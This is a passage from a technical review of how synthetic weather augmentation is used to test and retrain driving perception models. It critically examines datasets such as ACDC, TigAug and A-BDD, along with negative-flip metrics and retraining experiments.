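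The overall correlation doesn't fully justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to photograph bad conditions, even setting aside fog and night. The correlations compare models' scores, not how far those scores drop from clear images, and a model that segments clear images well will tend to score well on both synthetic alterations and real bad conditions. A useful control would be to correlate the models' scores on clear images with their scores on ACDC. If that correlation were also about 0.76, the synthetic alterations would have added little to the prediction.

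A correlation also doesn't measure how large the failures are. If three models scored 60, 50 and 40 in synthetic snow and 30, 20 and 10 in real snow, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the synthetic test overestimated each model's score in real snow by 30 points. And these scores cannot show whether a model misses the same objects in both kinds of snow.

### How ACDC pairs its images

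Comparing individual objects requires real images of the same place in good and bad weather. Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) collected such pairs in Switzerland for the *ACDC* dataset. It has 4,006 labelled images of fog, night, rain and snow, about 1,000 of each, and a clear daytime image for every one. They drove each route once in bad conditions and once in good ones, then matched the two recordings by GPS position, aligning whole sequences to avoid mismatches where a route loops.

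Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image alone, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill in regions that had been unclear. A mask records which pixels needed this second step, so a tester can separate objects that a model overlooked from objects that people couldn't identify either.

But the paired images match only approximately. A GPS error of a few metres shifts the viewpoint, so a sign's label from one image doesn't line up with the sign in the other. More importantly, the traffic has changed. A pedestrian in the clear image is gone from the foggy one, so nobody can check whether the model would have detected her in both. ACDC can therefore reveal new corner cases only for stationary objects, such as signs, poles and walls, and only after someone matches them between the images.

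Another dataset, CATS-V2V, has ten drives at each of ten locations, in varying weather and light, according to *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026). All the drives share one detailed map, which should make fixed objects easier to match across drives, but the traffic differs each time.

### Weather, or another camera and other traffic

A model trained on Cityscapes usually does worse on real foggy images from ACDC, but fog is only one of the differences between the two datasets. The extended version of ACDC includes labels for 1,503 of the clear images, which makes it possible to separate some of these differences. The table shows results for DeepLabv2, a segmentation network, and Faster R-CNN, a detector, both trained only on Cityscapes. AP50 is another name for mAP@50.

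| Test images | DeepLabv2, mIoU | Faster R-CNN, AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 65.1 | – |
| ACDC, clear | 51.7 | 25.9 |
| ACDC, fog | 33.5 | 19.7 |
| ACDC, night | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| ACDC, rain | 44.5 | 23.9 |
| ACDC, snow | 40.2 | 29.2 |
| ACDC, all bad conditions | 38.0 | 20.8 |

DeepLabv2 scores 27.1 points lower on ACDC's bad-condition images than on Cityscapes, but it already scores 13.4 points lower on ACDC's clear-weather images. Only the remaining 13.7 points are lost between ACDC's clear and bad conditions, so attributing the whole drop to weather would make its effect look about twice as large. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the clear-weather loss to the change of camera, since they consider the two datasets geographically similar. Differences between the streets may also contribute.

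The detector, Faster R-CNN, scored higher in snow than in clear weather, and so did FCOS, a second detector. For cars alone, Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 45.4 in the clear images and 51.9 in the bad conditions as a whole. A likely reason is that the bad-weather images happened to contain more cars that were close or unobstructed. The clear score also combines images from the routes of all four conditions, so it covers different streets from the snow score. If differences in traffic and streets can hide the effect of snow, they can also exaggerate the effect of fog.

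The camera's position also complicates the comparison, because it was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Differences between the clear and rainy images therefore include the effects of the glass and any drops on it.

A better design would add synthetic fog to ACDC's clear images and test one model on clear, synthetic-fog and real-fog images of each place. The synthetic and real images would come from the same city and camera, but the traffic and, in this case, the camera mounting would differ. Ruck and colleagues edited clear images from ACDC, but they judged only the realism of the results and ran no driving model on them.

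### When a failure changes the car's path

A missed object affects driving if it matters to the planned path and the model misses it for too long. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in about 21 metres. The car can therefore still stop in time if the detector misses a pedestrian at 60 metres but detects her at 40, but not if it first detects her at 15.

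Real weather also changes how much a failure matters. If the same car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs about 31 metres to stop. Detecting the pedestrian at 25 metres, which is early enough on a dry road, is then too late. A test that adds rain only to the image doesn't account for the longer stopping distance.

Perception scores can be poor predictors of driving performance. Lambertenghi and colleagues found limited evidence of this in simulator experiments, but they didn't trace individual errors from the image to the steering.

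Luo and colleagues test the planned path directly with ExceptionDrive. An editing program inserts a local hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle or a collapsed road surface, into a recorded scene and leaves the weather and the other traffic alone. The path that the human driver took may now run straight through the hazard, so it can't serve as the correct answer. Instead, the test marks a hazard region on the ground and checks whether the planned path, widened to the size of the car, enters it. A second score also counts how much distance the car keeps:

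$$\text{HCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - ur_i)\,\min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{safe}},\, 1\right)$$

For pair $i$, $ur_i$ is 1 if the path enters the region and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the smallest distance between the car and the region, and $d_{safe}$ is the required distance. A path that passes 1 metre from the region when the required distance is 2 metres scores 0.5.

The seven planners entered the hazard region in 78.1% (ST-P3, the best) to 92.1% (DrivoR, the worst) of the 3,181 pairs. Faulty edits probably explain little of this, since 163 of 168 randomly chosen pairs passed a manual check. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most after the edit, but it still entered the region in 78.9% of pairs, slightly more often than ST-P3.

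These rates lack a baseline for how often the planner's path crossed the same region before the edit. The region is usually ordinary road then, so driving over it is fine. If the original path crossed the region in 80% of scenes, a rate of 78% after the edit would mean that the planner almost ignored the hazard. If the original path crossed it in every scene, the same rate would mean that the planner avoided about a fifth of the hazards. Luo and colleagues have the paths before and after the edit for every pair, so they could calculate the baseline.

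The rates also don't show whether a planner overlooked the hazard or noticed it and planned badly. In a separate experiment, a language model chose the right driving strategy from the images in 51.9% of cases. Its accuracy rose to 70.7% when it also received a short written record of the hazard, which included a recommended strategy. Some of its errors may therefore have come from failing to notice hazards, but the recommendation would also help a model that had already noticed them.

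ExceptionDrive can't show how often the car would crash, because the planner doesn't control a moving car and can't replan as the hazard gets closer. The hazards also have no real counterparts, so the pairs isolate the planner's response to an edit but don't show whether it would respond the same way to a real collapsed road.

### What synthetic and real tests each leave out

Augmentation can change one condition while keeping the street, traffic and labels the same, which no real recording can do. It can also produce combinations of conditions that a test driver might wait years to encounter. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* varies weather and light together on fixed scenes and maps the combinations in which each detector still meets a required score. For example, five fog densities and five light levels would give 25 versions of each scene.

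But a synthetic test includes only the effects that someone thought to model or that a generator learned from its examples. On a real wet road, lorries throw up spray, headlights reflect off the asphalt, dirt and water collect on the lens, and people put up umbrellas and hoods. *Worsening Perception* (2021) measured the effect of real drops on the camera. A detector's mAP was 0.79 in good weather, 0.80 with very light drops and 0.59 with heavy ones. It fell further in real darkness, to 0.27 at sunset and 0.01 at night. Each condition had its own images, so differences in the scenes may explain part of these changes.

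Perception models therefore need real tests even where the synthetic ones are good. *FogDrive*, which presents a synthetic dataset, recommends validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) similarly recommends measuring how simulated rain differs from natural rain, then checking whether the difference changes the conclusions of the perception test.

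A small real sample can provide good evidence against a high failure rate but not a low one. Suppose a synthetic test suggests that a model misses 10% of pedestrians in fog, and a team has photographs of 30 pedestrians in real fog. If the model did miss 10%, it would have about a 4% chance of finding all 30, so finding them all would be good evidence against that rate. If the true rate were 2%, the model would find all 30 more than half the time.

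Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tests its cars in both real and simulated snow. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The company also tests loss of grip on closed courses and simulates rare events, such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Its cars carry radar and laser scanners as well as cameras, and heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Adding synthetic snow to camera images doesn't test the radar, laser scanners, heating elements or cleaning system. Waymo gives no failure rates for real or simulated snow, so outsiders can't tell how well its simulations predict failures on the road.

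## What training on augmented images does to the corner cases

When augmentation exposes failures, engineers often add altered images to the training set and retrain the model. The retrained model usually does much better on altered images, but that doesn't show that it will miss fewer pedestrians in real fog, or that it still detects the pedestrians it used to detect in clear weather.

### Counting before and after

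A before-and-after comparison has four steps:

1. Divide the recordings into training and test scenes, so that no street appears in both.
2. Add fog to the test images and count the model's new corner cases.
3. Add fog to copies of the training images and retrain the model on them.
4. Count again on the same test images.

A model retrained on images with added fog needs to be compared with a control model that gets the same amount of extra training on unaltered copies of those images. Only the difference between the two retrained models is evidence of the fog's effect. Lambertenghi and colleagues did their retraining without this control.

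Retraining can also raise all of a detector's confidence scores. At a fixed threshold, the detector then finds more pedestrians but also reports more that don't exist. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines this trade-off without retraining, by choosing a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather. To compare two models fairly, a tester can set their thresholds so that both produce the same number of false alarms on clear images.

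The second count must cover every object, including those the model got right the first time. Suppose fog caused 900 new corner cases. After retraining, the model gets 500 of these objects right in both the clear and foggy images, fails on 300 in fog alone, and fails on 100 in both. It also fails in fog on 150 objects that it used to get right in both images. Rechecking only the original 900 would find only 300 of the 450 new corner cases. The 100 objects that became persistent corner cases also lower the count, although the model has got worse on them.

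### Four test sets

| Test images | What a gain shows |
|---|---|
| Same augmentation, other scenes | The model has learned to handle this alteration. |
| Different augmentation | The improvement is not limited to the alteration used in training. |
| Real bad weather | The training helps in the condition it was meant to imitate. |
| Unaltered images | The model has also improved in ordinary conditions. |

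Training on augmented images most easily improves a model's performance on images altered in the same way. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) calls it trivial adaptation when developers apply known test alterations to the training set. In its experiments on image classifiers, errors depended strongly on how similar the training and test alterations were, so gains on one set of alterations may not extend to dissimilar ones.

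A different augmentation is therefore a strong test only if it differs enough from the one used in training. According to earlier work cited in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), training on camera-shake blur also helps with defocus blur, and vice versa. If a model was trained on synthetic fog, testing it on another program's fog would show whether it had learned the first program's peculiarities. Testing it on an unrelated alteration, such as motion blur, would show whether it had become more robust in general.

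Images of real bad weather are the most relevant test, but the datasets are often small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images, too few to measure a small gain reliably.

### Traffic lights in twelve variations

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, tested and retrained detectors that find traffic lights and report their state. Their tool alters labelled street images in twelve ways:

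- weather: rain, snow, fog and lens flare
- camera: overexposure, underexposure and motion blur
- traffic lights: changing their colour, moving, adding, rotating or shrinking them

The traffic-light edits are meant to keep the scene plausible. When the tool turns a red light green, it also flips the housing so that the red lamp stays at the top, and it changes every red or green light in the image so that signals for the same direction still match. It moves a light sideways by only the width of its bounding box.

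The tool uses two kinds of metamorphic relation. Weather and camera effects should leave the detector's output unchanged, while edits to the lights should change the output to match the edited image. Lu and colleagues use mAP@50:95 to judge whether the outputs agree. They report mAP for whole test sets and show examples of individual failures, but they don't count the new corner cases.

They used two datasets, LISA from California (36,265 images) and Bosch (10,300). For retraining, they added a random 20% of the altered training images to the original training set, usually one alteration at a time. The table gives the results for LISA, averaged over the twelve alterations.

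| Detector | mAP, unaltered | mAP, altered | mAP, unaltered, after retraining | Relative gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 0.615 | 57.1% |
| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 0.628 | 71.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 0.443 | 115.5% |
| SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 0.326 | 76.8% |

Across both datasets, the alterations lowered mAP by an average of 39.8%. The average drop ranged from 17.1% for shrinking the lights to 63.9% for rotating them, and was 50.3% for fog. These averages weight every detector equally, including SSD on Bosch, which scored only 0.057 before any alteration.

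Retraining raised mAP on the altered images by an average of 67.5%. A YOLOv5 model trained on all twelve alterations reached an mAP of 0.608 on the altered LISA images, nearly matching the 0.615 that the original model scored on unaltered ones.

These gains were measured on the same augmentation used in training, at the same fixed settings. Lu and colleagues did not test the retrained models separately on real bad weather, so the results don't show whether training on synthetic fog helps in real fog. LISA consists of continuous video, and Lu and colleagues don't say whether they kept frames from the same video together when they split the data. If they didn't, the test images may show the same traffic lights as the training images.

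### Removing the unnatural images

Lu and colleagues also asked three graduate students to remove unnatural-looking images from the altered LISA sets, which took two person-months. The students rejected an average of 27.9% of the images per alteration, with a range of 1.3% to 56.2%, leaving about 2,700 to 6,100 of the 6,166 images in each test set. Many of the rejected snow and fog images hid the traffic lights completely. Most of the rejected lens-flare images showed sun glare at night, and moved or rotated lights often had badly blended edges.

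The original models' scores fell less on the cleaned test sets than on the uncleaned ones, so part of the measured drop had come from poor test images, including some in which the light was impossible to see.

The team then trained new models after replacing the rejected images with other altered images. On the full altered test sets, these models mostly scored slightly lower than models trained on everything. On the cleaned test sets and on unaltered images, the two groups scored about the same. Lu and colleagues conclude that unnatural images do no harm and seem to make the models more robust. But the advantage appears only on test sets that contain unnatural images, so the models may have learned features peculiar to those images. For example, a model that detects a light hidden behind opaque fog may be inferring its position from the junction, or may have memorised it from a neighbouring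 video frame.

### Synthetic rain and real rain

*A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) offers a test on real weather. The researchers selected 1,820 fair-weather daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K, after removing unusable and wrongly tagged ones. They made 35 altered versions of each image, using seven effects at five intensities, and kept the original labels. A network estimated the distances for fog and reflections, and the segmentation labels showed where to place the grey sky and the sun. The researchers chose the settings by eye.

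The researchers started with DeepLabv3, a segmentation network trained on BDD100K. It scored 61.43 mIoU on BDD100K and 50.67 on real rain images from ACDC. They trained a separate copy of the network on each of the 35 versions, without first selecting promising images, and tested all the copies on the real rain images.

| Added effect | Mean mIoU on real rain | Range over five intensities |
|---|---|---|
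| Rain streaks | 51.76 | 51.41–52.09 |
| Wet street, with lens drops at high intensity | 51.14 | 50.67–51.56 |
| Sun glare and shadows | 50.98 | 50.68–51.31 |
| Overcast sky | 50.86 | 50.31–51.22 |
| Puddles | 50.65 | 50.41–50.84 |
| Dense fog | 50.17 | 49.30–50.71 |
| All rain effects and fog combined | 49.86 | 48.37–50.76 |

The best version gained 1.42 points, and 11 of the 35 fell below the starting score. Even the small gains are probably too high, because the team trained each copy for 30 rounds and kept the round that did best on the same rain images. Over 30 rounds, a copy that had learned nothing useful would probably score slightly above the baseline in at least one. Sun glare, for instance, appeared to improve performance in rain. A control trained on the 1,820 unaltered images would have shown how much of each gain came from the selection and the extra training. The streaks probably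 help somewhat, since they beat sun glare at every intensity.

The most complete rain simulation gave the worst result. A weather classifier trained on real photographs classified more than 91% of these images as fog at the three highest intensities, so the added fog may have dominated the other effects.

Assion and colleagues suggest choosing training images by their FID from real rain, which had a correlation of −0.77 with the final score. That correlation comes almost entirely from seven versions with heavy fog or heavy combined rain, which were far from real rain and did badly. Among the other 28, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about +0.2. FID might therefore help to reject very poor images, but not to choose among the better ones. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) found in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that repainting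 synthetic images in other styles worsened their FID but made them useful for training image classifiers.

### Training on one condition, improving in another

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained a segmentation network on clear ACDC images, either alone as a baseline or with added images of bad weather, and repeated each experiment ten times. Some of the added images were made with simple augmentations (filters and overlays), and others were generated by a pipeline that combined a driving simulator, a diffusion model and a GAN. The table gives mIoU on real images.

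| Added training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 |
| Simple augmentations | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 |
| Simple and generated | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 |
| Real bad weather | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 |

At night, simple augmentations achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that real images did, but they achieved only about 15% of it in snow and none in fog. In bad weather, adding generated images to the simple augmentations brought almost no further improvement. The generated images helped most in clear weather, which Shapiro and colleagues attribute to the much larger number of synthetic images.

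Training on other conditions can improve detection in fog more than training on fog does. In a separate experiment, Shapiro and colleagues trained an object detector on clear images plus one generated condition. Its average precision on real fog was 46.45% after training on generated fog, 47.15% after generated rain and 48.40% after generated night. With real training images, rain and snow likewise raised the score in fog to about 51%, while fog raised it only to 44.60%. Differences in the objects these images contain may explain part of these results.

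Mixing synthetic images with real ones may work better than either alone. *WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, 2026) trains 3D detectors on a combination of simulated bad weather and automatically labelled real recordings, and reports average precision gains of up to 13%.

### Learned artefacts

A model can learn an editing artefact if the artefact helps predict the label. If every pasted traffic light has a faint seam and nothing else in the image does, a detector can find the pasted lights by their seams. It would then do well on test images from the same editor without improving on the road. To check for this, a tester can paste in patches of empty background with the same kind of seam and see whether the detector reports traffic lights there.

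Artefacts can also make training less effective. When Shapiro and colleagues added the raw output of one diffusion model to simulator images, the detector's average precision on real images fell from 29.89% to 20.61%, though some labels probably no longer matched the images either. Another diffusion model lowered the score only to 29.46%.

### Losses on clear images and failures elsewhere

Training on altered images can lower performance on ordinary ones. In *TigAug*, Faster R-CNN lost 3.6% of its mAP on unaltered LISA images, while the other three detectors lost nothing. The simple augmentations in Shapiro and colleagues' experiment lowered performance in clear weather by 0.37 points. Michaelis and colleagues' detector lost much more, scoring nearly 8 points lower on clear images after training on repainted street images. Assion and colleagues report no scores on clear images after retraining,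 although they trained on altered images alone, which makes such a loss more likely.

Some robustness scores can hide a loss of accuracy in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues divide a detector's average mAP in bad weather by its mAP in clear weather. If retraining lowered the clear-weather score from 0.60 to 0.50 and left the bad-weather score at 0.40, the ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.80.

Even an unchanged total can conceal new failures. Researchers who study model updates call an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate over $N$ inputs as

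$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\,new} \neq y_i,\; \hat{y}_i^{\,old} = y_i\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}_i$ is a model's prediction, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. New corner cases compare one model on two images, while negative flips compare two models on one image. Suppose a retrained detector finds 200 more pedestrians in clear images than before but loses 180 others. Its total has risen by 20, and its negative flip rate on 10,000 objects is 1.8%. If the 180 are mostly children close to the car, the update has made the car more dangerous.

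Some negative flips come from retraining rather than augmentation, because two training runs on the same images can produce models that fail on different objects. The control model's flip rate shows how many to expect without augmentation. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that, in extreme cases, negative flips include inputs on which a model is highly confident, for instance because it relies on a misleading cue.

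### Mobileye's variants of known failures

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a commercial version of this process in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). According to the company, a tool called Meteor searches millions of hours of recordings for failures that recur in similar situations. A second tool, Genario, then generates training variants of those situations with different light, weather, road layouts and obstacles.

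Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, explain Mobileye's method in more detail. Meteor proposes a cause for a failure, for example that the model overlooks people whose legs are hidden. It retrieves or generates more images of such people and runs the model on them. If the loss is significantly worse than average, the tool accepts the explanation and adds images of this kind to the training data. The training objective is

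$$\min_\theta \max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for a kind of situation and $G(s)$ for the variants of it. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output $f_\theta(x)$ is from the correct answer $y$. The method looks for the situation with the highest average loss, trains the model on it, and repeats the search. If training shifted the failures to another situation, a later round could find them there, provided that Meteor can describe the situation and retrieve or generate examples of it.

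The test for accepting an explanation measures failures before training. Mobileye publishes no count of failures after training, so its statement that the tools help resolve rare failures remains a company claim. Generated variants need a control, as edited images do.

### Does a trained-on condition stop being a corner case?

Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training data contain enough of it, so no test is needed to show this. With augmentation, that conclusion applies only to images that resemble the synthetic fog, and real fog may still be far from anything in the training set.

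If a corner case is defined as a model failure, we can only tell whether training has removed it by counting the model's failures again. Failures can persist even when the training data includes the condition where they occur. After training on real night images, Shapiro and colleagues' network still made many more errors at night, scoring 62.12 mIoU compared with 78.82 in clear weather.

In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) counted corner cases again after retraining, though with simulated scenes instead of altered photographs. One person drove a simulated car while seeing only the output of a segmentation network. A second person saw the normal picture and intervened when the situation became dangerous, and each intervention counted as a corner case. The team collected 50 corner cases involving pedestrians, put 1,500 images from them into the training set in place of ordinary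 ones, and trained the network from scratch. As a control, they trained another network on ordinary scenes with about as many pedestrian pixels. The two drivers then repeated the test without knowing which network they were using.

| Training data | Distance driven | Interventions | Reported average distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 121 km | 13 | 7.73 km |
| More pedestrians | 163 km | 21 | 7.52 km |
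| Corner cases | 153 km | 11 | 13.84 km |

The control matters because the corner cases also gave the network more pedestrians to learn from. On separate images of dangerous situations, the IoU for pedestrians rose from 0.46 to 0.54 with more pedestrians and to 0.57 with corner cases, so most of the gain didn't require corner cases. On ordinary scenes, the mIoU fell slightly, from 0.761 to 0.752.

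The driving results favour training on corner cases more clearly. However, dividing the distance by the number of interventions gives 9.3 km per intervention for the network trained on ordinary scenes, not 7.73 km, which makes the improvement smaller. With only 13 interventions in one test and 11 in the other, chance could easily produce a difference of this size.
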